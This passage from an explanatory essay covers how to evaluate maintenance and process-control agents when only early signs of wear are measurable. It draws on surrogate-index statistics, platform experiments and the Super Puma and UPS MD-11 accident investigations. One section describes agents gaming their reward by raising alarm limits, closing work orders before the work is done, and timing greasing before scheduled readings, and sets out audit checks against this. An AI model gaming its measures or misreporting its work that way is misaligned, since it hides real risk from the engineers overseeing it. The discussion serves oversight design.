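In a randomised trial, the estimated effect of the agent is the difference in the average index between its pumps and the others:

$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{\text{agent}}m(s_i,x_i)-\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{\text{old rule}}m(s_i,x_i).$$

Besides random assignment or an equivalent, the method needs two assumptions. The first is full mediation (Prentice's criterion again), which means the policy must affect the outcome only through the signs. The second is comparability, which means the signs must relate to the outcome in the trial just as they did in the old records.

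Suppose that in the old records, 0.5 percent of pumps with low vibration and 5.5 percent of pumps with high vibration failed severely within a year. Six months into a trial, 10 percent of the pumps under the old rule and 20 percent of those under the agent have high vibration. The index combines these shares with the old failure rates, giving a yearly risk of 1.0 percent for the old rule and 1.5 percent for the agent. One reading from about 200 pumps in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in vibration. Counting severe failures would take 7,840 pump-years in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference in risk.

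The estimate can still be badly wrong. In the old records, staff usually replaced a bearing soon after a high reading, so 5.5 percent is the risk of failure when a high reading is usually followed by a prompt repair. If the agent leaves such bearings until the next shutdown and their risk is 12 percent, the agent's true failure rate is 2.8 percent. The trial would show a 50 percent increase when the rate had nearly tripled.

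Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, which raised average employment over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. They tried to recover this result using only the first few quarters of data from Riverside. They used data from three other places in California to estimate how early jobs, earnings and welfare payments related to employment over the nine years. With six quarters of data, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points, while averaging the effect over those quarters gave 11.7. With one quarter, the index gave only 1.1.

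This is a good result, but nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough. Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions cannot be tested with only the early signs from a trial and the outcomes in old records. With all nine years of data they could run a test, and the comparability assumption failed it, although the estimate was close. Without the assumption of full mediation, the data from the six quarters were consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. The nine-year average also includes the first six quarters, so a sixth of the outcome was already known, whereas a plant that fitted new bearings eighteen months ago has seen none of the failures that occur after three years.

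### When the sign improves and failures rise

In *Criteria for Surrogate End Points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the "surrogate paradox", in which an action improves the sign and a better sign goes with a better outcome, yet the action makes the outcome worse. For example, suppose an agent has every pump greased more often. The extra grease quiets many bearings, but it also damages the seals and adds four percentage points to every pump's risk of failure.

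| | Old rule | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy pumps | 300 | 100 |
| Failures among noisy pumps | 30 (10%) | 14 (14%) |
| Quiet pumps | 700 | 900 |
| Failures among quiet pumps | 14 (2%) | 54 (6%) |
| All failures | 44 | 68 |

Failures rise by 55 percent under the agent, but an index based on the old records would predict a fall of 36 percent, to 28 failures. Quiet pumps fail less often than noisy ones under both policies, so a plant that checked whether noise still predicts failure would find nothing wrong.

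The best-known real case is a trial of two drugs for people who had recently had a heart attack. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* reports that irregular heartbeats are associated with more deaths from heart disease, and that drugs that reduced them were approved on that evidence. According to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991), 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died during an average follow-up of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

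The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions for spotting the danger beforehand, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists:

- Could the action do direct harm that bypasses the sign? The grease did this by damaging the seals.
- Could something else explain why the sign goes with the outcome? Careful mechanics may both keep vibration low and prevent failures in other ways, and an agent that lowers vibration does not make the mechanics more careful.
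- Could the action improve the sign on different machines from those where the sign matters? An agent might quiet pumps with loose covers and leave the worn bearings alone.

A strong correlation between sign and outcome gives no protection. In an example from Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, the action raises the sign by 1 and lowers the outcome by 1 for everyone, where higher is better for both. Both also depend on a background characteristic with weight $\alpha$, and their correlation is

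$$\frac{\alpha^2-1}{\alpha^2+5}.$$

With $\alpha=10$ the correlation is 0.94, yet the action is harmful in every case.

A sign can also mislead when the action helps but there is not enough labour to treat every machine. Suppose a crew can service only 50 of 100 pumps. For half of the pumps, servicing greatly reduces vibration and prevents one failure per 100 services. For the other half, it reduces vibration slightly but prevents five failures per 100 services. Choosing the pumps whose vibration would drop most prevents 0.5 failures on average, while choosing at random prevents 1.5. Xu and colleagues show the same reversal in general form.

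Averaging the sign itself is another mistake, even where Prentice's criterion holds exactly. If 100 pumps all vibrate at 0.12 inches per second and each has a 1 percent risk of failure, the plant can expect one failure. Suppose an agent brings 90 of them down to 0.08, where each has a 0.5 percent risk, and lets the other ten rise to 0.40, where each has a 20 percent risk. Average vibration falls to 0.112, but expected failures rise to about 2.5. The surrogate index avoids this error because it converts each reading into a risk before averaging.

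*Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) shows how to estimate the probability that the paradox will occur in a new study. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) extends this to data from several past studies, and its simulations use 10 or 25 studies. Few plants have completed that many trials of maintenance policies.

### What online platforms have learned

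Online companies also have to make decisions before they have long-term results, and they run far more experiments than any plant. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a one-day workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run, although they often change size. At Pinterest, for instance, notification badges initially raised daily use by 7 percent, but the effect later shrank to 2.5 percent.

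*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,098 variants from 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. Conclusions drawn from a surrogate index after 14 days matched those from the measured results after 63 days about 95 percent of the time.

That figure should be compared with a baseline. About 79 percent of the two-month results were not statistically significant, so always predicting "no significant effect" would have been right 79 percent of the time without using any data. Of the variants that the index would have selected for launch, 79 percent were also clear winners at two months, and the index identified 65 percent of all such winners. None of the variants it would have selected turned out to be significantly harmful. Still, 63 days is not very long, and the first 14 days made up 22 percent of the outcome period.

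In some longer experiments, the early results did reverse. Facebook removed some quality checks from one group of users' feeds, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of advertising. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. When Facebook sent only relevant notifications, time spent on the site fell at first but was higher after a year.

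Participants suspected that publications overstate how common such reversals are, because reversals make interesting stories. That may be true of platforms, but we can't safely assume it of maintenance. Postponing work usually saves money before it does harm, as with the six-year replacement limit, so it resembles Facebook's low-quality feed more than a typical Netflix test.

Platforms often struggle to find a better predictor of a long-term outcome than an early measurement of the same outcome, such as first-week use as a guide to use over six months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, early measurements work poorly for infrequent events such as travel bookings, for which companies need other signals. Severe pump failures are much rarer than bookings, so an early count of them is almost useless and the plant has to rely on signs of wear.

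The workshop preferred to learn how early effects relate to late ones from experiments rather than ordinary records. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) does this with 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, and finds that full mediation and comparability both failed there. The method predicts an experiment's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days by finding past experiments with similar early effects and fitting a line to their later effects. It needs at least as many past experiments as early measurements, and usually many more. Large platforms run more than 10,000 experiments a year, while a pump fleet might finish one every few years.

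The workshop's warnings about the limits of an index seem to apply fully to machines:

- An index works best for the kind of change it came from. One from notification experiments can mislead about changes to ranking, and one from greasing trials may do the same for replacement ages.
- A permanent change keeps affecting the outcome after the early measurements end, which breaks full mediation. An agent also keeps making decisions after the last reading.
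- Companies stop obviously bad experiments early, so they have less long-run evidence about harmful changes than about good ones. A responsible plant would have the same gap.

Participants also agreed that a few long experiments are enough to test an index, even if they are too few to build one. A plant with a single long trial can at least check whether its index would have predicted the result.

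### Checking a sign before an agent learns from it

Using a poor surrogate becomes more dangerous when software learns from it, because the software will look for whatever action improves it most. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, describe a series of checks to make first. They work at the online marketplace Thumbtack, where software chose one of about five phone notifications to send to each user. The outcome that mattered took 30 days to measure, so the software learned from an early signal instead. The checks are:

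1. **Alignment.** Compare the average signal and the average outcome across actions, as well as across individuals. If the actions with the best signals have the worst outcomes, stop.
2. **Need for a learning agent.** See whether choosing separately for each case does better than always taking the single best action.
3. **Speed of learning.** Replay old records step by step. In one test, two signals pointed to the same best policy and looked equal in a single overall estimate. One was available for every case and the other for 10 percent of cases, and the complete one led to much faster learning.
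4. **Honest intervals.** Don't trust an interval because it is narrow. On click records from a fashion retailer, the direct method gave a click rate of 0.438 to 0.474 percent, when the true rate was 0.420.
5. **Delay.** Add the wait for the signal, the time to collect enough cases and the wait for the final outcome. More cases do not shorten the last of these.

The alignment check is the most useful one for maintenance. In a simulation, the signal and the outcome correlated at +0.77 across individuals but −1.0 across actions, and a policy that maximised the signal did 50 percent worse than choosing at random. The grease example is similar because quiet pumps do better under either policy, but the policy with more quiet pumps does worse.

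At Thumbtack, the signal in use had a correlation of about −0.8 with the outcome across five messages. This is a warning rather than proof, because five messages in random order would give −0.8 or lower about 7 percent of the time. The company then tested a policy based on a signal that had passed the checks. The policy did better than random assignment in one group of users but produced no overall business gain, which the researchers attribute to the messages being too similar for the choice among them to matter. They did not compare the new signal with the old one in a randomised trial, so the practical benefit of the checks is still unknown. Lee and colleagues treat passing the checks only as a reason to run a live test.

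For a pump fleet, the alignment check needs the true outcome under each action, which takes years to observe. Ordinary failures or the wear on opened bearings can partly substitute for that outcome, but they are also surrogates, although better ones than vibration.

### Paying for some of the true outcomes

A plant can pay for some better outcome measurements, for instance by having a technician open a bearing. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, study how to spend a limited budget on such measurements. Their software acts, receives the surrogate, and then decides whether to pay to learn the true outcome.

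The evaluation uses inspections most often when the policies being compared would have acted differently and the surrogate leaves a lot of doubt. If both the agent and the old rule would have replaced a bearing, opening it doesn't help to choose between them. If the oil is full of metal, the technician will probably learn little that the plant doesn't already know.

The method then corrects for the cases it did not check, in the same way as the doubly robust estimator. Let $\hat y$ be the wear predicted from the vibration, $y$ the true wear, $p$ the probability of opening the bearing, and $q$ equal to 1 if a technician opens it and 0 otherwise. The value that the software learns from is

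$$\tilde y=\hat y+\frac{q}{p}\,(y-\hat y).$$

Suppose the prediction is 30, the true wear is 60, and the probability $p$ that a technician opens the bearing is 0.2. The value is then 180 when a technician opens the bearing and 30 when nobody does. The average is $0.2\times180+0.8\times30=60$, which is correct even though the prediction was only half the true wear.

With $T$ decisions and a budget of $B$ checks, the guaranteed upper limit on regret is proportional to $1+\sqrt{T/B}$, apart from minor factors. Checking one case in ten therefore roughly doubles the limit compared with checking every case. Lee and Kosorok tested the method on synthetic data and video recommendations, where checking a case doesn't affect anything else. Opening a bearing to check it usually ends its service life, so checking one that is still in service is itself a maintenance decision.

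### Agents that learn to improve the sign

Once an agent's reward depends on an early sign, training favours anything that improves the sign, whether or not it prevents failures. In an online example from the workshop, past experiments show that users who return within seven days tend to stay. A team can get more users to return by sending a notification every seven days, but returning may then no longer predict staying.

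A maintenance agent could do much the same with alarm limits. Suppose it raises the vibration limit so that a failing bearing exceeds it for only four weeks before seizing, instead of eight. With a reading every 13 weeks, the share of failing bearings that trigger an alarm drops from 62 to 31 percent. Alarms halve, which looks like better maintenance, but the share that seize without warning rises from 38 to 69 percent.

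The simplest protection is to deny the agent permission to change alarm limits. But an engineer then has to review every change, including sensible ones, and some false alarms will continue for longer than necessary.

An agent rewarded for having few overdue jobs could close work orders before anyone has done the work. This doesn't require advanced software, since staff at the British utility recorded four times as much work as they actually did. A supervisor can check by inspecting a random sample of closed jobs. If 10 percent were falsely closed, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. At 1 percent, the chance is only 26 percent, so rare but important omissions need a larger sample or a separate check on the critical pumps.

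The agent could also time its work to make the measurements look better. If fresh grease quiets a worn bearing for a week, greasing each pump the day before its quarterly reading would make all four readings in the year look good. An extra reading on a random date unknown to the agent would fall within a quiet week only one time in 13. One such reading per pump per year would add 200 readings to the fleet's usual 800. Permanent sensors would make this timing harder to exploit, but someone has to buy and maintain them.

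Rewarding several signs at once also helps, because it is harder to improve all of them without improving the machine. Athey and colleagues make this point about clickbait, which raises clicks on an advertisement but not the time people spend on the website. But a complicated index of signs is hard to explain, and the workshop's participants said people stop trusting an index when nobody can tell them why it changed.

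A plant can keep one sign out of the reward and use it only to check the agent. If the agent is rewarded for reducing vibration, and vibration falls for a year while metal in the oil increases, an engineer should open some bearings before giving the agent more authority. Leaving out a sign makes the reward less complete, and the check loses much of its value if the plant later adds that sign to the reward. The check also misses faults that affect neither sign.

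## Damage that monitoring did not show

Some faults affect no reading. Suppose every pump in the fleet has the simple safety switch proposed earlier, which stops the pump if it vibrates too much. If the switch fails, the pump runs as before, and nobody finds out until a technician tests the switch or a bearing starts to seize. Nowlan and Heap's 1978 report on aircraft maintenance put these hidden failures in a class of their own and prescribed a periodic check that the item still works.

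A hidden failure differs from undetected degradation, in which the item still works while a crack grows that the monitoring misses. It also differs from an ignored warning, in which the monitoring registers the damage but people dismiss the message or never see it. Each problem needs a different remedy. Testing whether an item works will reveal a dead switch, but it will miss a crack halfway through a gear's rim because the gear still turns. A more sensitive crack detector won't help if staff misread the warnings they already get.

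### The chance that a safety device is dead

Suppose switches die unnoticed at a constant rate $\lambda$, and staff test each one at intervals of $\tau$ and immediately repair any that are dead. At time $t$ after a test, the probability that a switch is dead is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ when that number is small. It rises from zero just after a test to about $\lambda\tau$ just before the next, so its average is about half of that:

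$$\frac1\tau\int_0^\tau\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt\approx\frac{\lambda\tau}{2}.$$

A bearing can seize at any point between two tests of the switch, so the chance that the switch has already failed when this happens is its average chance of having failed over that interval. If the switch's failure rate is 0.02 per year, that chance is 1 percent with yearly tests and 4 percent with a test every four years.

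Suppose a maintenance agent saves labour by having staff test each switch every four years rather than every year. Each January, they then test 50 of the 200 switches instead of all of them.

| Year | Switches tested | Dead switches found | Share of tested switches that were dead | Average number of dead switches during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any year, old policy | 200 | 4 | 2% | 2 |
| 1, agent | 50 | 1 | 2% | 5 |
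| 2, agent | 50 | 2 | 4% | 7 |
| 3, agent | 50 | 3 | 6% | 8 |
| 4, agent | 50 | 4 | 8% | 8 |

Reported faults fall by three quarters in the first year, while the average number of dead switches more than doubles. By the fourth year, staff are finding four dead switches a year, as they did before the change, but four times as many are dead at any moment. The share of tested switches that are dead shows the problem only from the second year, and it is noisy because there are so few faults.

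The damage would take even longer to show up in spills. If two bearings a year fail dangerously, the fleet would average about one spill every 50 years with yearly tests and one every 12 or 13 years with tests every four years. Even at the higher rate, there is a 73 percent chance of no spill in four years. An evaluator doesn't have to wait for any of this, because they can calculate the 4 percent from the agent's test schedule and a failure rate that the plant can estimate from its old tests.

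The formula underestimates how much of the time a switch is dead if the test misses some faults. Suppose the yearly test checks the switch's wiring but not its vibration sensor, and so misses one fault in ten. Those faults remain until staff replace the switch, say after 20 years. They add $0.1\times0.02\times20/2$, or 2 percent, to the 0.9 percent from faults that the test can find. The switch is then dead 2.9 percent of the time. Testing it every month would only reduce this to 2.1 percent, so checking the sensor in the yearly test would help more.

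### A particle in a helicopter gearbox

On 1 April 2009, the main rotor came off a Super Puma helicopter (registration G-REDL) flying from a North Sea oil platform to Aberdeen. All 16 people on board died. The official British investigation, *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011), traced the accident to the gearbox between the engines and the rotor. A fatigue crack had broken one of eight planet gears, which circle a central gear. The investigators could not establish exactly where the crack began. *EC225 helicopter accident in Norway*, a statement by the European aviation regulator EASA, attributes this to several parts that were never found.

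The helicopter had a health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) with 18 vibration sensors. Its software reduced the signals to condition indicators, which are indirect measures of damage. Only about 19 percent of the indicators had a threshold that could trigger an alert, and none of these were for bearings. The gearbox also had chip detectors, magnetic plugs that catch metal particles in the oil. A particle set off a warning if it was at least about 2.3 millimetres long and bridged a gap in the plug for 15 seconds. Warnings from the part of the gearbox containing the planet gears went to a data card that staff read on the ground, not to the cockpit.

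The first warning came on the afternoon of 24 March, eight days before the accident. By the end of the day the card held 667 warnings, probably because one particle kept making and breaking contact. Nobody saw them. The card had not closed down properly, apparently because more than ten hours of running had filled it, so the ground software displayed no alerts and printed no health report. The software still copied all the data, and the warnings could be seen by opening the right menu. The operator had known that cards could lock up, but told the investigators it had not known the full consequences.

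On 25 March the card worked, and an alert appeared after the first flights of the day, but the helicopter had already left again. When it returned, engineers checked the chip detectors and found nothing. The card from that trip held 94 more warnings, and a second check found a particle measuring 2.88 by 0.8 millimetres. The operator planned to replace the gearbox.

The operator then cancelled the replacement. One reason was that engineers had replaced the rotor head on 1 March, a job that had left particles behind on other helicopters. The engineers also called the manufacturer, Eurocopter (now Airbus Helicopters), about an odd vibration trend on a different gear, which later proved to be an anomaly in the ground software. They mentioned the particle, but Eurocopter's specialist understood that it came from another part of the gearbox. Using a task card that had no pictures of typical particles,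 the engineers decided that theirs was silver or cadmium plating, which the card described as "unimportant". They did not open the planet gears' module to look for more particles, although the maintenance manual required it.

For the next week, engineers inspected the chip detectors and read the data card every time the helicopter came back to Aberdeen, and found nothing. The next warning came during the final flight, about three minutes before the gearbox lost its oil pressure, but the crew could not see it. During those three minutes, the co-pilot told the company by radio that the helicopter was serviceable.

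That clean week was weak evidence, because the detector could easily miss debris. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Aircraft Accident Report 2/2011* (2011) lists as a contributory factor a ring of magnets inside the gearbox, which reduced the chance of detecting debris. Suppose the first particle implied a 20 percent chance that a gear was failing, and a failing gear had a 30 percent chance of producing another detectable particle in the following week. Finding none would lower the chance of a failing gear only to 15 percent. If the detector caught 95 percent of failing gears, the same clean week would have lowered it to about 1 percent.

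Parts of the monitoring had themselves failed without anyone knowing, so they were hidden failures too. The software used the wrong speed ratios for the planet gears' module, which invalidated every indicator meant to detect the vibration pattern of a damaged bearing there. After a change to the sensors in 2007, the software also analysed one set of bearings with data from a sensor mounted elsewhere. None of the bearing indicators had a threshold, so even correct values would not have triggered an alert, but the errors meant that anyone looking for a trend would have seen meaningless numbers.

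A plant evaluating an agent should test the whole chain from sensor to work order by feeding in signals from known faults. If the chain detects 29 faults in a row, the plant can be 95 percent confident that it detects at least 90 percent of such faults. Some tests should also interrupt the data on purpose, by filling a data card or withholding a report, to see whether the agent investigates the gap or assumes that nothing is wrong.

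The comparison with an agent is weaker for the decisions of 25 March. HUMS only gave advice, and people decided what to do about it. Software that applied the manual strictly would have had the module opened, without the misunderstanding that occurred over the telephone. But on 24 March, an agent that read only the summary screens would have had no more information than the engineers did.

Fixing the monitoring took years. Eurocopter corrected the sensor error in July 2009. In July 2010, engineers found metal particles in the gearbox of another helicopter of the same type, flown by the same operator, and investigators again found a locked card. New ground software that could recognise the problem became available in April 2011, and Eurocopter told all operators about it that September.

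### A gear that gave no warning

On 29 April 2016, a newer model of Super Puma, registered LN-OJF, lost its main rotor near Turøy in Norway, and all 13 people on board died. According to the Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident Near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018), a planet gear in the same stage of the gearbox had broken from fatigue. The crack started at a microscopic pit in the surface on which the gear's bearing rolls. It then grew beneath the surface, shedding few particles, before turning towards the teeth and splitting the rim. The investigators found no evidence that the operator's maintenance had contributed.

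People misread a warning on G-REDL, but on LN-OJF the chip detectors gave no warning of the fracture. More frequent inspections would probably not have helped. The Accident Investigation Board Norway concluded that the cracks had developed within at most 260 flying hours. Inspecting the chip detector every 25 hours, as G-REDL's maintenance programme required, would have given engineers about ten chances to find a particle in that time, but only if the gear had released one that reached the detector. The earlier calculation for bearings, in which shorter inspection intervals catch more failures, assumes that the damage produces a detectable sign before failure.

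Few planet gears of this type reached their intended life, because inspectors rejected them at overhauls or when a gearbox was removed early. The rejected gears could have provided further evidence, but Airbus Helicopters did not routinely examine them to understand the damage.

An agent's owner needs a list of the failures that the agent's sensors can't detect. For the pumps, the list would include cracked shaft seals. If a part can fail in one of these ways, a clean reading should never be a reason to leave it in service longer.

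Pumps are easier to protect than helicopters in one respect, because an independent switch can stop a pump when a bearing starts to seize, whereas nothing else held the helicopter's rotor on when a planet gear broke. But a plant with an unusual pump may have only a few worn seals a year to examine, while a helicopter manufacturer can collect rejected gears from operators worldwide.

The Accident Investigation Board Norway wrote that the measures taken after 2009 had not been enough to prevent another loss. EASA replied that people should judge those measures by what was known at the time. That is a fair defence against blame and avoids the outcome bias described earlier, but it doesn't make the monitoring any better. The European design rules for large helicopters had not specified how well a chip detection system must work, and the Accident Investigation Board Norway (2018) recommended that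 they should. *Follow-up of safety recommendations*, a list posted on a pilots' forum, indicates that EASA then planned to change the rules so that manufacturers would have to show that their detectors are effective.

### UPS flight 2976

UPS flight 2976, an MD-11 cargo aircraft, crashed on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025. Its left engine came off as the nose lifted, along with the pylon that holds it under the wing. Three crew members and 12 people on the ground died, according to *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* (Homendy, 2026), from a hearing of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The aircraft was under ordinary scheduled maintenance. No AI system was involved, but the case is relevant because the schedule was a policy like any other, and the airline appeared to be following it.

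At the back of the pylon, two metal lugs hold a bearing, and a bolt through the bearing connects the pylon to the wing. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes fatigue cracks in both lugs. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* adds that the bearing's outer ring had split in two along a groove, with fatigue across about 75 percent of the broken surface. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), an account of the NTSB's May 2026 hearing, reports that the ring cracked first. It also reports that earlier incidents had already shown that a damaged ring could change the load on the lugs and crack or bend them.

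None of the listed work on this part of the aircraft was overdue:

| Work on the left rear mount | When due | Status at the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections, general and detailed | Every 72 months | Done 48 months earlier |
| Lubrication of the bearing | Every 24 months or 4,800 hours | Done 17 days earlier |
| Special detailed inspection of the lugs | At 29,200 flights | Not yet due, at 21,043 flights |

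In 2014, Boeing, which had bought the aircraft's original manufacturer, applied to raise the threshold for the special inspection from 19,900 flights to 29,260 (Aviation Week's figure). The US aviation regulator, the FAA, approved the change. Under the old threshold, the inspection would have been due 1,143 flights before the accident, though that might still have been too early to find the cracks.

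Boeing received its first report of a broken bearing ring in 2002. The ring had split in half and one lug was bent, but the NTSB found no evidence that Boeing's safety process reviewed the case. In September 2007, a maintenance company found a broken ring and a cracked lug on an aircraft with only 6,058 flights. Boeing's safety board reviewed this case and decided that there was no safety issue. It reasoned that a crack in a lug would hardly grow, that the second lug would hold if the first one failed, and that mechanics looked at the assembly every 30 months.

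The crash disproved the argument about the second lug, and the argument about inspections did not match practice at UPS. Boeing had assumed two kinds of visual inspection, each done every 60 months, with 30 months between one kind and the other. At UPS the interval was 72 months, and the NTSB gives the same date, 28 October 2021, for the last inspection of each kind.

Boeing told airlines about the broken rings in a service letter in 2008 and an updated one in 2011. In the later letter, Boeing described four failures on three aircraft and stated that they would not endanger a flight. Neither letter mentioned damage to the lugs. UPS reviewed both and decided each time that it didn't need to act. Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn’t Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026) reports that mechanics at the company that maintained the aircraft told investigators they had not known of the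 2011 letter.

The parties still dispute who should have acted. Boeing had added a closer check of the bearing to the maintenance manual. UPS argues that Boeing never added this check to the approved schedule, which would have made it compulsory, and that Boeing called the existing inspections sufficient in its letter (ABC News, *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off*, 2026). The maintenance company points out that Boeing also wrote in the letter that changes to the bearing inspection were warranted. The letter seems to support both readings, which is a serious fault in a safety document.

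The reports were also scattered. Investigators found ten earlier bearing failures. Airlines or repair companies had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA, including only two reported to both, and had reported one to neither. An FAA adviser testified that a crack found in a lug in 2007 was never reported to the joint safety process, and that the decision might have been different if it had been.

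The fault was more common than the ten known failures in 23 years suggested. When UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s after the crash, it found broken rings on three of them. These failures were hidden, since the aircraft had been flying normally. If three aircraft had had broken rings a year earlier, a thorough inspection of ten chosen at random would have had a 78 percent chance of finding at least one, and an inspection of five about 49 percent. The inspections would have been expensive, because the bearings are hard to examine without removing the engines, but the airline could have spread the work over planned engine changes.

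A maintenance agent also works with classifications like Boeing's. Somebody has marked a fault as harmless in its data or instructions, and the agent gives that fault low priority. An evaluator should require a written reason for each such classification and check whether new cases contradict it. Boeing's classification rested partly on the claim that the lugs would hold, so every bent or cracked lug should have prompted a review.

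One way to test this is to give the agent the old incident reports one at a time, in order, and see when it asks an engineer to look again. The evaluator has to mix in reports of faults that stayed harmless, because an agent that raised the alarm about every broken part would pass a test of only the MD-11 reports but be useless in practice. Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year under the joint process. About half are potential safety issues, and only 50 to 100 of those lead to compulsory action. Reviewers who know the outcome are likely to think the warning signs were more obvious than they were.

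The test covers only part of what went wrong. The central mistake was an engineering judgement about how a structure carries load, and an agent at UPS would have received the same reassuring letters as the staff. It could not have learned much about damage on other airlines' aircraft by making better use of UPS's maintenance records. Its best chance of catching the mistake would have been to ask for the evidence behind the letters or to recommend opening up a few mounts.

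UPS has retired its MD-11s. The FAA allowed the model to fly again in May 2026 with new bearings and more frequent inspections. Fox Business' *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections* reports that Boeing's redesigned bearing has a life limit of 4,000 flights. The aircraft that crashed had made more than five times that many. At the close of its hearing, the NTSB (2026) said its final report would give the probable cause and its recommendations. ABC News expected that report in late 2026 or early 2027.

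### What audits of predictive maintenance can measure

Accident reports show in detail how monitoring failed, but finding out how often it succeeds takes an audit of a whole programme. In December 2022, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the armed services had made limited progress with predictive maintenance of military equipment, although it had been Defense Department policy for years. The services could describe individual successes but did not consistently measure the results.

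A collection of monitoring successes leaves out the failures that the monitoring missed and, like the "avoided failures" discussed earlier, has no baseline. An auditor who visited G-REDL's operator on 23 March 2009 would have found a modern monitoring system with no recorded chip warnings since the gearbox was installed. The auditor could not have told from this whether the gearbox was healthy or the monitoring was poor.

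HUMS is one of the better documented industrial systems of this kind, but even here it would be hard to compare helicopters with and without the system directly. Britain made vibration monitoring compulsory in 1999 for helicopters with more than nine passenger seats. Ten years later, 44 of the world's 82 helicopters of G-REDL's model had HUMS. Comparing gearbox losses between those 44 and the rest would have been almost meaningless, because such losses are so rare. The two groups also differed in other ways, since national rules and operators' choices determined which helicopters had the system.

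Auditors could learn more by starting with the damage and working backwards. Whenever an overhaul shop rejects a gear, someone can check whether the monitoring had flagged that gearbox. If a shop rejects 20 damaged gears and the system had flagged five of them, its estimated detection rate is 25 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 9 to 49 percent. Even this imprecise estimate would be enough to stop an operator from treating a lack of alerts as a reason to extend the life of its gears.

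The result applies only to damage visible in the shop, and gears that reach the shop may differ from those that break in flight. A crack that grows from a microscopic pit to a fracture within 260 hours will often start and finish growing between two overhauls. For faults that develop this quickly, an auditor has to rely on test rigs, where engineers can start a crack deliberately and see whether the sensors respond before the gear breaks.

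## Process agents whose savings come before the wear

A process agent can cause wear, because it sets how hard a plant runs. Meters show within hours how much energy it has saved or how much more the plant has produced. The same settings may foul a heat exchanger with scale, corrode a pipe, age a catalyst or wear a compressor by making it start and stop more often. The plant pays for that damage years later, usually from the maintenance budget, so the cost may never count against the agent.

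Suppose an agent saves 100,000 dollars of energy a year but shortens the life of a 3-million-dollar compressor set from 15 years to 10. The cost of the set, spread evenly over its life, rises from 200,000 to 300,000 dollars a year, which cancels the saving. With interest at 7 percent a year, the extra cost is still about 98,000 dollars a year.

The agent's value depends on how long the set will last, which nobody will know for years:

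| Life of the compressor set under the agent | Cost of the set per year | Agent's net gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years (no extra wear) | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 12 years | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 years | $300,000 | $0 |
| 8 years | $375,000 | −$75,000 |

If the compressors' life falls to ten years, they use up 10 percent of it in the first year, compared with 6.7 percent before. An inspector who can estimate wear only to within five percentage points could not tell the difference. A three-month trial would show a saving of 25,000 dollars and no sign that the compressors had lost the same amount in value.

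### Live trials from 2018 to 2026

In 2016, Google began using software that recommended cooling settings to the operators of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a later version that applied the settings itself. Every five minutes it read thousands of sensors, predicted how much energy different settings would use, and chose the most efficient ones that met its safety limits. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the use of a similar algorithm for chillers on a university campus and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic.

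The chemical industry's best-known trial took place on a distillation column at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa (2022) reported on the first 35 days, when the chemical company JSR owned the plant, and Yokogawa (2023) on the whole field test.

| Trial | Length | Baseline | Result | Wear measurements reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Nine months | The centres' own past efficiency | Efficiency 12% better at launch, about 30% better after nine months | None |
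| Two chiller plants | Three months each | Rule-based controller, on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy | None |
| Distillation column, first phase | 35 days | Manual control | Product met its standards; no figure for energy | None |
| Distillation column, whole test | Almost a year | Earlier manual control | 40% less steam | None |

The chiller study has the best evidence on energy. The agent and the old rules controlled the same plants in the same season, and engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, which made them a stronger baseline. But the trials took place between the hot and cool seasons, and the agent saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, so the saving over a full year could be lower. The agent also retrained every day and engineers fixed its software during the trial, so the results are averages over many versions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*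 describes the study as two live field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout.

Google's 30 percent saving is harder to interpret because it is a comparison with the past. Measuring energy per unit of cooling largely corrects for changes in load, but not for a cooler year or cleaner chillers. The effect on wear could go either way, because operators had learned from the earlier software to spread the cooling over more machines, each running under a lighter load. Google had kept the agent within a narrow operating range and planned to widen it to save more energy. The agent might cause extra wear in the wider range even if it caused none in the narrow one.

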